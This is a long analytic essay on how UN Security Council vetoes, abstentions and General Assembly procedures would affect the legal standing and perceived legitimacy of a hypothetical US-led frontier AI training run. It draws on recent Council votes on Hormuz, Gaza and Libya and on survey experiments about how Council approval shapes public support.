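A veto does not change the law, so if no rule forbade the training run before the vote, the Council's refusal to declare the project lawful does not make it unlawful. The United States took a similar position on military action in April 2026, after China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Its envoy said the failed vote did not restrict what the United States could do, according to The Jordan Times' *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

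A failed request for Council approval would still hurt the United States politically. China would have stated its objections before the whole Council, and governments that had avoided taking a position would have recorded one. A company thinking of joining the project might take the vote as a warning.

The sponsors would be in much more trouble if the project's authority depended on regular renewal. In October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reports that a Russian draft to extend the mission then got only three votes in favor, with one against and eleven abstentions. The mission's 35-year-old mandate was due to expire the next day. An AI project that ran on a Council mandate could lose it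 in the same way, even if most members wanted the work to continue.

The veto also stops the Council from condemning a permanent member's project. The United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft against the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, and Russia vetoed one deploring its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and China could each block a resolution against their own AI project in the same way. An Indian or Emirati project would have no such protection unless a permanent member chose to use its veto for it.

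The Council can thus change the legal position of an American or Chinese project only if the country that owns it agrees. This makes that country's position safer than a list of likely vetoes suggests, but it also protects rivals' projects that alarm that country.

### Why a sponsor may vote on its own project

A government on the Security Council can vote on its own project. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and Article 52(3), which covers settling local disputes through regional bodies.

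The restriction reflects a compromise made in 1945. A state could reasonably abstain from a vote on how to settle its own dispute, since the Council would normally only recommend a solution. Enforcement under Chapter VII might involve the permanent members' own armed forces, so states accepted that those members should be able to block it. If the draft invoked Chapter VII, the United States could therefore vote for its own AI project, and China could veto the draft.

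The United States might see Chapter VI of the UN Charter as a way around China's veto. If the draft resolution only recommended terms for settling a US-Chinese dispute over the project, both countries would have to abstain. Nine of the other thirteen members could then adopt it, provided that none of Britain, France or Russia vetoed it. The resolution would count as a Council recommendation, but it would not bind China.

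China would almost certainly vote anyway, and it could point to decades of other members doing the same. Security Council Report cites eight occasions between 1946 and 1951 when members complied with the rule. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. In one of the few later cases of compliance, Argentina declined to vote in 1960 on a resolution about Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann in Argentina.

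When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked Article 27(3) in explaining its vote. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in future disputes. Governments have become more vocal about the rule since 2022, and in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members called for full adherence to it. Nine states outside the Council repeated the call at a Council debate in November 2025, but no Council member did.

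China could also argue that the rule doesn't apply, either because the disagreement is a "situation" and not a "dispute" or because the draft belongs under Chapter VII. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the opinion would come too late for a training run that was about to begin. The United States also uses its veto to protect its interests, so it would have little reason to revive the rule for one vote.

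### Climate, weapons in space and the Strait of Hormuz

Recent vetoes support most of this reasoning. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 156 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 22 by China and 18 by France as of 7 April 2026. Since 1990, Russia has cast 42, the United States 27 and China 19, while Britain and France have cast none.

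China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. It has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone, as it did on drafts about climate and about weapons in space.

| Text | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and security, December 2021 | 12 | Russia (veto), India | China |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, April 2024 | 13 | Russia (veto) | China |
| Iranian attacks on neighbouring states, March 2026 | 13 | None; adopted | China, Russia |
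| Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, April 2026 | 11 | China, Russia (vetoes) | Two others |

The climate draft, sponsored by Ireland and Niger, would have made the UN consider climate risks in its work to prevent conflict. It did not threaten any Russian programme, but Russia argued that it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of wars. India, then an elected member, wanted climate left to the UN's climate treaty. A permanent member could veto an AI draft on the same ground, objecting to the Council's involvement in a technology even if it did not object to the project itself.

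The 2024 draft on space by the United States and Japan is closer to the AI case. It would have affirmed the existing treaty ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. American officials had recently accused Russia of working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied. Russia called the draft politicised and objected that it left out other kinds of weapons. The next month, Russia's own draft, which covered all weapons in space, got seven votes.

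The treaty already bound Russia, so the American draft would have added little to its legal obligations. But it would have drawn attention to a programme that Washington had publicly accused Russia of running. Limits on AI that formally applied equally to both countries could provoke the same reaction if one had just accused the other of exceeding them.

The Hormuz vote is the most revealing because China and Russia openly said they were withholding legitimacy. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February 2026, and the war that followed disrupted shipping through the strait. In March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, a text from Bahrain condemning Iranian attacks on neighbouring states. China and Russia abstained (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*).

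Bahrain then spent nearly three weeks drafting six versions of a resolution to protect shipping. After China objected to authorizing force, Bahrain removed the authorization and an explicit reference to binding enforcement, according to The Express Tribune's *China and Russia veto UN resolution on protecting Hormuz shipping*. The final text only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships. China and Russia vetoed it on 7 April.

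China and Russia explained their votes in the General Assembly nine days later. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, China said that the Council must not give "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorized military operations. Russia recalled Resolution 1973 of 2011, which authorized the protection of civilians in Libya, and said that other states had read it far too broadly. It added that removing the references to Chapter VII and to "all necessary measures" had not solved the problem.

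This matters to an American diplomat drafting an AI resolution, because China and Russia still thought the text could help the United States after Bahrain had removed almost everything binding. A few weeks earlier, they had let the Council condemn Iran, a country friendly to both, so they apparently objected more to a text that might justify American action than to criticism of a partner.

The vote fits Voeten's model, even though the draft failed when the United States plainly could act alone. President Trump had given Iran until that evening to open the strait (PBS NewsHour, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, 2026). But a superpower's freedom to act helps it only if the draft offers others a better outcome than they would get by refusing. Bahrain's text put no limits on American bombing, so China and Russia had little to gain by accepting it.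 A ceasefire followed shortly after the vote, and both claimed that their vetoes had helped diplomacy, though the timing does not prove this.

China and Russia again used their vetoes on 17 September 2026, against an American draft on a panel of experts to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, reports eleven votes in favour, two against and two abstentions, the same count as on Hormuz. The veto suggests that an AI inspectorate that needed the Council to renew it could be blocked if relations between Council members had worsened.

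The published record still leaves out many failures. Sponsors often drop or rewrite a draft when a permanent member threatens to block it, a threat diplomats call a "pocket veto". The drafts that reach a vote are therefore a biased sample, put forward by sponsors who expect to win or who want to force an opponent to veto in public. If the American AI draft never reached a vote, China had probably already said in private that it would block it.

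### Why a resolution that rivals could block is worth having

A critic could conclude that Council approval is worthless to a frontier AI project because the Council will reject any text that would substantially help it and adopt only texts too weak to matter.

Consent is also informative because members can refuse it. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states use the Council to inform foreign leaders and publics about their intentions and the likely consequences of their policies. This works because the Council's members have different interests. Approval from five close allies of the United States would mainly show outsiders that they are allies, but if China lets a project pass, outsiders have some reason to think that a government with good intelligence services and strong motives to object found the terms tolerable.

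Suppose a government in Jakarta thinks the American project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous for outsiders. If a club of American allies would approve 95 per cent of safe projects and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, its approval should raise Jakarta's estimate that the project is safe from 50 to about 54 per cent. If China would let through 40 per cent of safe projects and 5 per cent of dangerous ones, its consent should raise the estimate from 50 to about 89 per cent. Its veto should lower the estimate only to about 39 per cent, because China would block many safe projects too.

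These percentages are also invented, but a frequent objector's consent is generally much stronger evidence than its objection. The United States would therefore gain more credibility from Chinese consent than it would lose from a Chinese veto.

This reply has limits because China's vote would not always be evidence that the project is safe. China might let the resolution pass in return for a secret American concession on trade or Taiwan. It might also have been deceived, or plan to sabotage the project anyway. Publishing the terms of the bargain would help outsiders judge the vote, though governments may be reluctant to do so. The reply also doesn't help the United States obtain China's consent in the first place.

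### Whether the General Assembly could stand in

If China vetoed the American draft, the United States could take it to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly would have to debate the veto even if the United States did not do this. Under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure of 1950, any nine Council members can also refer a deadlocked matter to an emergency session of the Assembly, and permanent members cannot veto the referral. The Council has done this eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022. A resolution in such a session needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

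A General Assembly resolution could not forbid sabotage, since it would only be a recommendation, but it could still help governments that wanted to cooperate. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe created one. The Assembly might similarly recommend that the American project have an inspectorate, which willing states could then set up and pay for.

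A General Assembly majority would be much less useful for changing the behaviour of a major power that had voted no. On 12 September 2025 the Assembly voted 142 to 10, with 12 abstentions, to endorse a declaration calling for an end to the war in Gaza and a path to Palestinian statehood. The United States voted against it, and six days later vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on the war. China could similarly disregard an Assembly majority for an American AI project.

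In *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, Wang (2025) proposes expanding the Council to 21 members and letting 15 of them, together with two-thirds of the General Assembly, override one permanent member's veto, but not two. Wang heads the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank. This change could save a joint US-Chinese project from a Russian veto, but the American draft would still fail if China and Russia both opposed it. The proposal would also require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

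For now, an Assembly vote would be most useful before the Council voted. A large majority could discourage a veto by a nearly indifferent permanent member, such as Russia in the case of the joint project. An Assembly vote would be riskier for the American draft, because many governments would demand a share of the technology in return for their votes, and China could seek an Assembly resolution against the project, which the United States could not veto.

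## Whether abstention counts as acceptance

China might abstain on a revised American draft. The United States would then announce that the Council had approved its project, and China would maintain that it had never agreed to it. Both could be right, because a permanent member that abstains lets a resolution pass and must obey it afterwards, but may still reject the sponsor's claims.

### Why an abstention does not block a resolution

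Within months of its first meeting, the Council abandoned the literal reading of "concurring votes" in Article 27(3), under which all five permanent members must vote yes. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, disliked an Australian draft resolution on Franco's Spain but did not want to defeat it, so he abstained. The Council treated the resolution as adopted. Gromyko warned that his abstention should not be regarded as a precedent, but it became one because every permanent member sometimes wants to withhold support from a resolution without vetoing it.

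In the Namibia case, South Africa argued that Resolution 284, in which the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 22 of its opinion. It found that over many years the Council's presidents and members had consistently treated a permanent member's voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution, and that UN members in general had accepted this.

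The Court added that the practice had survived the amendment of Article 27 in 1965. This point is stronger than it looks because the amendment made abstentions more consequential. The Council previously had eleven members, six of them elected, and needed seven votes to adopt a resolution, so at least one permanent member had to vote yes. Since 1965, nine of the ten elected members can adopt a resolution even if all five permanent members abstain. Something close to this happened in December 1973, when the ten elected members adopted Resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part in the vote.

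A strict reader could object that the Court let the Council amend a treaty through repeated practice. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed the general problem in conclusions finished in 2018, which the UN General Assembly annexed to its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). According to these conclusions, an organisation's practice may help to interpret its founding treaty, but states have not generally recognised that practice can amend one. Defenders of the abstention rule therefore have to argue that "concurring" can mean "not opposing". This strains the ordinary meaning of the word, but no permanent member is likely to challenge the rule now, because doing so would put at risk resolutions that it values. China could not abstain on an AI resolution and then claim that the resolution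 had failed because China had not voted for it.

### Why the abstaining state is still bound

Article 25 requires members to carry out the Council's decisions even if they voted against them, so a state that only abstained can hardly be exempt. Its consent to the particular decision does not matter, because it consented in advance when it joined the UN.

Russia, for example, abstained in March 2011 on Resolution 1973, which authorized force to protect Libyan civilians and tightened sanctions on the Libyan government. Russian officials criticized NATO's use of the resolution for months, but in August President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree applying the resolution's sanctions in Russia.

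The number of abstentions makes no legal difference either. A resolution with nine votes in favour and six abstentions is as binding on states as a unanimous one.

A permanent member that abstains gives up its only means of preventing a duty from arising. It cannot escape that duty by objecting after the vote.

### When silence becomes acceptance

A state can obey a resolution without accepting the legal claims behind it. Lawyers test for such acceptance by asking whether the state acquiesced, meaning that it stayed silent when it ought to have protested.

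The classic case concerned Preah Vihear, a temple on the Thai-Cambodian border. In 1907 French officers drew a map for Siam, now Thailand, that put the temple in French-ruled Cambodia. Siamese officials received the map, asked for more copies and did not complain for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. The judges held that Siam had acquiesced because its authorities did not react at the time or for many years afterwards, as the Bangkok Post's *Temple ruling shocks Thailand* recounts.

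In 1984 a chamber of the same court rejected Canada's argument that the United States had acquiesced in its claimed maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Canada had issued permits to explore for oil on Georges Bank from 1964, and the United States did not formally protest until 1969. A mid-level American official had also written a letter that seemed to accept the Canadian line. The chamber held that acquiescence requires conduct that the other side may interpret as consent. It found the American conduct too brief and ambiguous, and it did not think an official of that rank could settle a boundary.

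The International Law Commission set out similar conditions for customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law. Under its conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a state's failure to react over time may be evidence that it accepts a rule, provided that it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

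A permanent member that abstains meets the first condition, because its diplomats have read the draft and can speak at the meeting. If it has a legal objection, the vote is an obvious occasion to raise it. An unexplained abstention on a plainly stated legal claim could therefore count against the state later, especially if it stayed quiet for years. Even then, the abstention would be weak evidence of acceptance. The Court observed in paragraph 22 that an abstaining member does not signify its objection to what others propose, but it did not say that abstaining signifies agreement. Governments also abstain because they are indifferent, because a friendly government has asked them to, or in exchange for something else.

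Silence can matter more on a question of procedure, because a state may lose the chance to object later. South Africa also told the Court that the Council should have treated Namibia as a "dispute", which would have required some members to abstain. The Court replied that South Africa could not raise this point for the first time in court, because it had been notified that the item was on the agenda as a "situation" and had not objected in the Council. If China thought that the Council was using the wrong chapter of the Charter for an AI resolution, it would have to object before the vote.

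States avoid most of these inferences by giving an explanation of vote, a short speech that goes into the official record. Britain gave one in October 1971, when the Council adopted, by thirteen votes to none, a resolution agreeing with the Namibia opinion. Britain and France abstained, and the British delegate, Sir Colin Crowe, told the Council that his government disagreed with the Court. When Lord Brockway asked why in the UK Parliament, Earl Ferrers answered for the government that the resolution was only a non-binding recommendation. Because Britain had twice denied the exact legal point at issue, nobody could afterwards treat its abstention as acceptance of the opinion.

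Gromyko's warning in 1946 was just as explicit, but it failed. The Commission's conclusions on customary law require an objecting state to express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. The Soviet Union did not maintain its objection, since it went on abstaining and did not object when resolutions passed despite other permanent members' abstentions.

A state also cannot use an explanation of vote to opt out of a Council decision. States joining a treaty can sometimes make a reservation that excludes an article, but the Charter has no similar provision for Council decisions. An explanation can still affect what a decision means. In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that interpreting a resolution may require looking at what Council members said when they adopted it and at how states behaved afterwards.

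### Kuwait, Libya and the Ramadan ceasefire

Permanent members abstained on each of these four resolutions, which all dealt with war.

| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678, November 1990 | Force to free Kuwait from Iraq | 12 | 2 | China |
| 1973, March 2011 | Force to protect civilians in Libya | 10 | 0 | China, Russia and three others |
| 2728, March 2024 | Ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan | 14 | 0 | United States |
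| 2803, November 2025 | American plan for Gaza | 13 | 0 | China, Russia |

In Resolution 678 the Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq if it had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. China abstained. Its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, explained that China could not vote for the resolution because these words allowed a war, but would not vote against it because Iraq was still defying earlier demands to withdraw, which China had supported. Another reason to let the text through was a meeting with President George H. W. Bush, who received Qian in Washington the next day, after more than a year in which the United States had restricted high-level contacts over the killings around Tiananmen Square.

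China's abstention on Resolution 678 in 1990 gave the coalition the same legal permission to use force as a yes vote would have. But when the United States cited that resolution in 2003 to justify invading Iraq, it could not credibly claim that China had agreed to the invasion, because China had declined to endorse force even to free Kuwait.

Resolution 1973, on Libya, passed with one vote more than it needed, with Russia and China abstaining. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that its sponsors had not explained how they would enforce a no-fly zone or what limits they would put on force. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said that many of China's questions had also gone unanswered, but that China had taken account of the Arab League's request for a no-fly zone. NATO then led a bombing campaign that ended only after rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and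 China protested that the Council had authorized force to protect civilians, not to change the government. The sponsors replied that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi held power.

The two abstaining states had good evidence that they had never welcomed a broad reading of the resolution, but much less evidence that this reading was wrong, because they had asked questions without giving their own answers. If Churkin had said before the vote that Russia understood the text to exclude attacks aimed at removing the government, the sponsors would have had to contradict him or let his reading stand.

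Russia and China responded on 4 October 2011 by vetoing a draft that condemned the Syrian government's violence against protesters, although it did not authorize force. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. Russia also had an ally and a naval base in Syria, so it might have vetoed the draft anyway. But the United States could expect similar opposition over AI if China abstained from a vote on one training run and Washington treated the abstention as consent to every later one.

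The United States was the only state to abstain on Resolution 2728 in March 2024, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan and the release of all hostages. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the resolution non-binding, while China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, insisted that Council resolutions are binding. They disagreed over the wording, since the text did not mention Chapter VII and its paragraph on the ceasefire and the hostages used the verb "demands" rather than "decides".

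The American abstention did not affect whether the resolution was binding. If "demands" created a duty, it bound the United States as well as Israel, and if it did not, an American yes vote would not have created one. The American statement mattered more than the vote, because Israel learned from it that its main arms supplier would not treat continued fighting as a breach. The fighting continued through Ramadan and afterwards. If the drafters of an AI resolution left room for it, China could weaken that resolution in the same way, by abstaining and then calling the ban on sabotage advisory.

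### The American plan for Gaza

Resolution 2803 is the closest parallel to a US-led AI project that the Council approves without China's support. The Council endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed the Board of Peace, a new body he would chair that would run the territory during a transition. It authorized the Board and states working with it to set up a military force, and decided that the Board and the force would stay authorized until 31 December 2027. These details come from the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Washington uses the same four main verbs in the hypothetical AI draft: welcomes, endorses, authorizes and decides.

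The Council knew very little about the body it was approving. PassBlue's *The UN Security Council Accepts US Plan for Gaza With Wariness* (2025) reports that Washington had not named any member of the Board except Trump. The official record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025), shows that China's first complaint was also about the lack of detail. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the United States should have set out the structure, composition and terms of reference of the Board and the force, and had not answered repeated requests to do so. He objected that the text neglected Palestinian rule over Gaza and did not clearly commit the Council to a Palestinian state. He wanted a larger role for the UN and more oversight than written reports, and he complained that the United States had forced a vote less than two weeks after introducing the draft.

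Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, was harsher. He compared the arrangement to the British Mandate for Palestine, said the force might become a party to the conflict, and described the Council as "relying exclusively on Washington's honour". He said that responsibility for carrying out the plan now lay with its authors and supporters.

China and Russia withheld political acceptance but left the legal permission intact. Neither country's ambassador called the resolution invalid or non-binding, or denied that the Board now had legal authority. The next day, Russia's foreign ministry referred to a "so-called Board of Peace" in its *Press release on the adoption of the UN Security Council resolution* (2025), but still described the Board as authorised to deploy the force.

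A yes vote can come with more legal reservations than an abstention, as Sierra Leone's did. Its representative stated for the record his understanding that the Board was temporary and could not acquire sovereignty, that the Council was in substance acting under Chapter VII, and that the law of occupation still applied. He added that nothing in the text could make the Palestinians' right to self-determination conditional on reforms. Sierra Leone had asked for clearer language on several of these points and did not get all of it. Denmark also voted yes but regretted that the text was unclear about the Board.

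Sierra Leone's statement would probably be more useful to it in a later legal argument than China's would be to China. Fu listed faults in the text but did not say how China would read the passages he found vague, so his speech would give a court little help in interpreting them.

Despite two abstentions, Trump called the result "one of the biggest approvals in the History of the United Nations", as *UN Security Council votes for US resolution on the Gaza peace plan* (Walton and Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reports. Few people who heard his announcement would have read Fu's speech. An American president could present a Chinese abstention on AI in much the same way.

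China and Russia gave similar reasons for not using their vetoes. Fu cited the positions of the Palestinians and countries in the region, and the need to keep the ceasefire. Nebenzia said that Russia had withheld its rival draft after many Arab and Muslim states supported the American one. Before the vote, the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, had asked how anyone could oppose a plan that the region most affected could accept. Denmark and Sierra Leone also said that regional support had influenced them.

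A sponsor could not easily repeat this with AI. China could defer to the Palestinians and their neighbours on Gaza because its own security was not at stake, but it would be among the states most endangered by an American superintelligence. Support from developing countries that expected a share of the benefits might make a Chinese veto more embarrassing, but it would not give China a reason to think itself safe.

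The Gaza resolution also required almost nothing of China or Russia, which did not have to send troops, pay for reconstruction or join the Board. The AI draft would forbid China to sabotage the project, which might be what China most wants to do. China's abstention in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it would abstain on the AI draft.

Events in 2026 support Fu's complaint about the Board's vagueness. In January, Trump and other leaders signed its charter at Davos. The charter gives the Board a role in conflicts generally and does not mention Gaza. A government can keep its seat beyond the normal three-year term by paying more than $1 billion in the first year. France declined to join, partly because the Board's purposes now went well beyond the plan the Council had endorsed. In February the Board held its first leaders' meeting, in Washington, where members promised money and troops for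 Gaza.

The Council approved a temporary administration for Gaza, so its authorization does not cover the Board's work anywhere else. But the Board could use the prestige of that approval elsewhere without another vote. An AI project could expand in the same way. If the Council welcomed "the project" without defining it, Washington could later add a military programme or a much larger training run under the same name.

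China stayed out of the Board, which was consistent with its speech in November. President Vladimir Putin, by contrast, offered it $1 billion from Russian assets frozen in the United States. The offer may have been mainly an attempt to use money that Russia could not touch. It still fits poorly with Nebenzia's warnings, and a lawyer arguing that Russia had come to accept the Board would cite it.

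China's abstention did not commit it to approving other American-backed operations. It had let the Council authorize the Gaza force to use "all necessary measures", but in April 2026 it vetoed the much weaker draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Fu said then that the Council must not license the use of force (China Daily, 2026). The Board's authorization in Gaza ends in December 2027 unless the Council acts again, and either China or Russia could veto an extension.

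### What China would concede by abstaining

Suppose the United States has improved its draft resolution on AI enough for China to abstain. An annex now describes a single training run, and the plan includes inspectors and a shared off-switch. The ban on sabotage invokes Chapter VII, begins with "decides", and lasts for two years.

By abstaining, China would concede at least that the vote to adopt the resolution was valid. It would have to obey the ban on sabotage as if it had voted yes, and it could not use its abstention as a defence if a Chinese agency corrupted the training run. While the authorization lasted, China would also struggle to argue that the run was unlawful and justified countermeasures.

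If China abstained, it would not have to help or praise the project. Nor would it have accepted that a second run was lawful, that the United States could use the finished system as it liked, or that there was a general rule allowing one state to build superintelligence with the Council's approval. According to the International Law Commission's conclusions, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it can be evidence of one. How a state behaves in connection with a resolution is also evidence, so China has reason to choose its words carefully.

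| What China's ambassador might say | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "China has serious concerns about this text." | Withholds political support but settles no legal point |
| "Our abstention does not recognise any State's right to develop superintelligence alone." | Defeats the inference that China accepted such a right |
| "We understand the ban to cover only the run described in the annex, and to lapse if inspectors lose access." | Supports a narrower reading where the text is unclear |
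| "We do not regard the ban as binding." | Fails against "decides" and Chapter VII, but might succeed against "calls upon" |
| "China reserves its right of self-defence." | Preserves a right that the Council could not abolish, without making sabotage lawful |

The third statement would probably be the most valuable to China, especially if the ambassador made it before the vote, because the United States would then have to object or risk appearing to agree. In the Gaza debate, only the United States spoke before the vote. Sierra Leone's representative gave his legal reading last, minutes before the meeting closed, and no one replied, so Washington's silence is very weak evidence that it agreed with him.

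The same rule could work in Washington's favour. The American ambassador could say before the vote that the United States understood the resolution to allow later runs on the same terms. If China then abstained and mentioned only general concerns, it would have missed a clear occasion to disagree.

China would also have to act in line with its speech. It could send inspectors without much risk, since the resolution would provide for them and their job would be to check the project. Buying a permanent share in the project, or asking the United States for permission to start a similar run in China, would be much harder to reconcile with a claim that it had never accepted American leadership.

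## Studies of whether Council approval changes what people and governments accept

A Chinese abstention would make the ban on sabotage binding, but the United States would also want the resolution to persuade other governments and their voters that the project is legitimate. It would also want China to leave the project alone even when nobody could prove a violation. Political scientists have studied how Council approval affects opinion, mostly by looking at support for wars. They have found that international backing can raise support a great deal, but they disagree about how much of the increase is due to the Council.

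### Why approval might persuade anyone

The oldest explanation is collective legitimation. Inis Claude called the Council a "dispenser of legitimacy" in 1966 (cited in Binder and Heupel, *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, 2015). On this view, approval matters because states accept the Council as the proper body to give it. A resolution would therefore give an AI project less legitimacy if states had a low opinion of the Council.

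Erik Voeten proposed a more political explanation in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* (2005). He sees the Council as a pact among elites that helps governments agree on which uses of power they should resist together. Council approval reassures them that the great powers have reached a bargain and that an intervention will not set those powers against each other.

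Thompson argues that outsiders learn about a state's intentions from a vote by the Council's diverse members. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) applies similar reasoning to voters at home. Most cannot judge for themselves whether a president is right to go to war, so they look to international bodies for another view. Terrence Chapman, another political scientist, adds that what voters learn depends on which states are voting. They learn little when a habitual opponent objects, because they expected it, but are alarmed when a close ally does.

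What an American sponsor should do depends on which theory is right. If Inis Claude is right, the sponsor should protect the Council's reputation and follow its procedures. If Voeten is right, nothing can replace a bargain with China. If the information theories are right, the sponsor should care most about the votes that would surprise people.

### American presidents and the Council

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied the rise in approval that American presidents often get when a conflict begins. They covered all militarized disputes between states from 1945 to 2001 and used regression analysis to control for other influences. Council support increased the rise by up to nine percentage points.

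This design has the advantage of using real crises, but it cannot fully separate the effect of approval from the reasons for it. The Council is more likely to support a president whose cause already looks good, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Voters may support such a war for the same reasons the Council does.

Leaders in other countries may also not get the usual rise in approval. Seo and Horiuchi (2022) found in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* that publics generally penalise their leaders for getting into militarized disputes. A Council resolution might therefore only reduce how much approval a leader loses.

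There is less systematic evidence on governments. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, point to Turkey, which let the American-led coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, when the Council had authorized force, and refused in 2003, when the Council had not. The comparison is suggestive, but the 2003 war also had a more ambitious aim, and Turkey had its own reasons to fear the break-up of Iraq.

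### Experiments that vary the vote

Survey experiments deal with this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. If support differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause.

Grieco and colleagues telephoned a national sample of Americans and asked about a hypothetical American intervention. According to *Social Cues* (Chu 2025), support rose by about 24 to 27 points when respondents heard that both NATO and the Security Council endorsed the mission. The experiment always paired the two endorsements, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Unpacking the Cues*, by Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, therefore separated UN and NATO backing in a later American experiment on a safe zone in Syria.

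Foreign publics are more relevant to an AI project than American voters. In *An ‘A’ for Effort* (2013), Tago and Ikeda asked about 2,270 people in Japan whether they supported American military action. Respondents read one of four accounts:

- the Council approved unanimously;
- it approved with the bare minimum of nine votes, while China and Russia abstained and four elected members voted no;
- China and Russia vetoed the draft;
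- the United States expected opposition and did not seek a vote.

Support was about the same in the first three groups and lower in the fourth. The Japanese public apparently gave the United States credit for seeking Council approval. Among these respondents, a divided vote with a Chinese abstention produced about as much support as a unanimous vote. Such a divided vote is roughly the best result the United States could hope for on its AI draft.

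Matsumura and Tago then varied which country cast the veto. They surveyed 2,149 people in Japan in 2014 and 1,257 in 2018. In their story, the government of an oil-producing country in the Middle East massacres protesters, and the United States asks the Council to authorize force. It then attacks whatever the Council does. The results for 2014 were:

| What happened in the Council | Supported American force | Supported sending Japanese troops |
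|---|---|---|
| Full support | 52% | 38% |
| Russian veto | 51% | 35% |
| Chinese veto | 48% | 30% |
| British veto | 41% | 25% |
| French veto | 38% | 23% |
| United States withdrew its draft | 36% | 23% |

A British or French veto clearly reduced support, and so did withdrawing the draft. Matsumura and Tago found no such effect for Chinese and Russian vetoes, but their groups were too small to rule one out. With about 309 people in each group, the four-point gap between full support and a Chinese veto has a margin of error of about eight points, so the veto might have had no effect or might have reduced support by as much as twelve points.

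In a 2018 experiment, researchers told some respondents that Chinese and Russian approval was rare, to test whether this would make the approval more persuasive. It made no significant difference. This counts against the argument that a frequent objector's consent should reassure outsiders more than anything else, though not decisively, because the comparison group also knew that the whole Council had agreed, and a foreign ministry would already know how China usually votes. Still, a sponsor should not expect ordinary voters to infer on their own that a frequent objector's consent is especially reassuring.

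In the 2018 survey, a failed vote changed respondents' views of whether the war was legal, whether it was legitimate, whether it served international society and whether it served American interests. It did not change their expectations about cost, duration or casualties. Matsumura and Tago conclude that beliefs about intentions did not matter, but whether the United States is acting for itself or for others is a question about its intentions, so the results fit Thompson's theory better than Matsumura and Tago acknowledge.

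In LSE's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015), Tago concludes that the United States should keep seeking approval until the Council formally accepts or rejects its request. He thinks this would impress the Japanese public more than a long list of countries joining the operation.

That advice may not suit the AI draft. Avoiding a vote on a war looks evasive because most people expect a government to go to the Council before it starts one. Nobody expects a company to do so before it trains a model, so the United States might lose nothing by never asking the Council to vote.

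### Whether the Council matters once allies approve

Chu argues instead that people take their lead from the group they identify with, which for Americans and Japanese is the liberal democracies. NATO represents that group more clearly than the Council does. The Japanese results could then reflect the views of Britain and France, whose support respondents might assume when only China and Russia objected.

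Chu tested whether Council approval changes public support using stories about an American intervention to protect civilians, varying NATO's position and the Council's position separately. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, support was 26.4 points higher when NATO alone endorsed the intervention than when neither body did. The Council's endorsement added another 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. In a smaller American survey, the average effect was 15.7 points for NATO and 6 for the Council.

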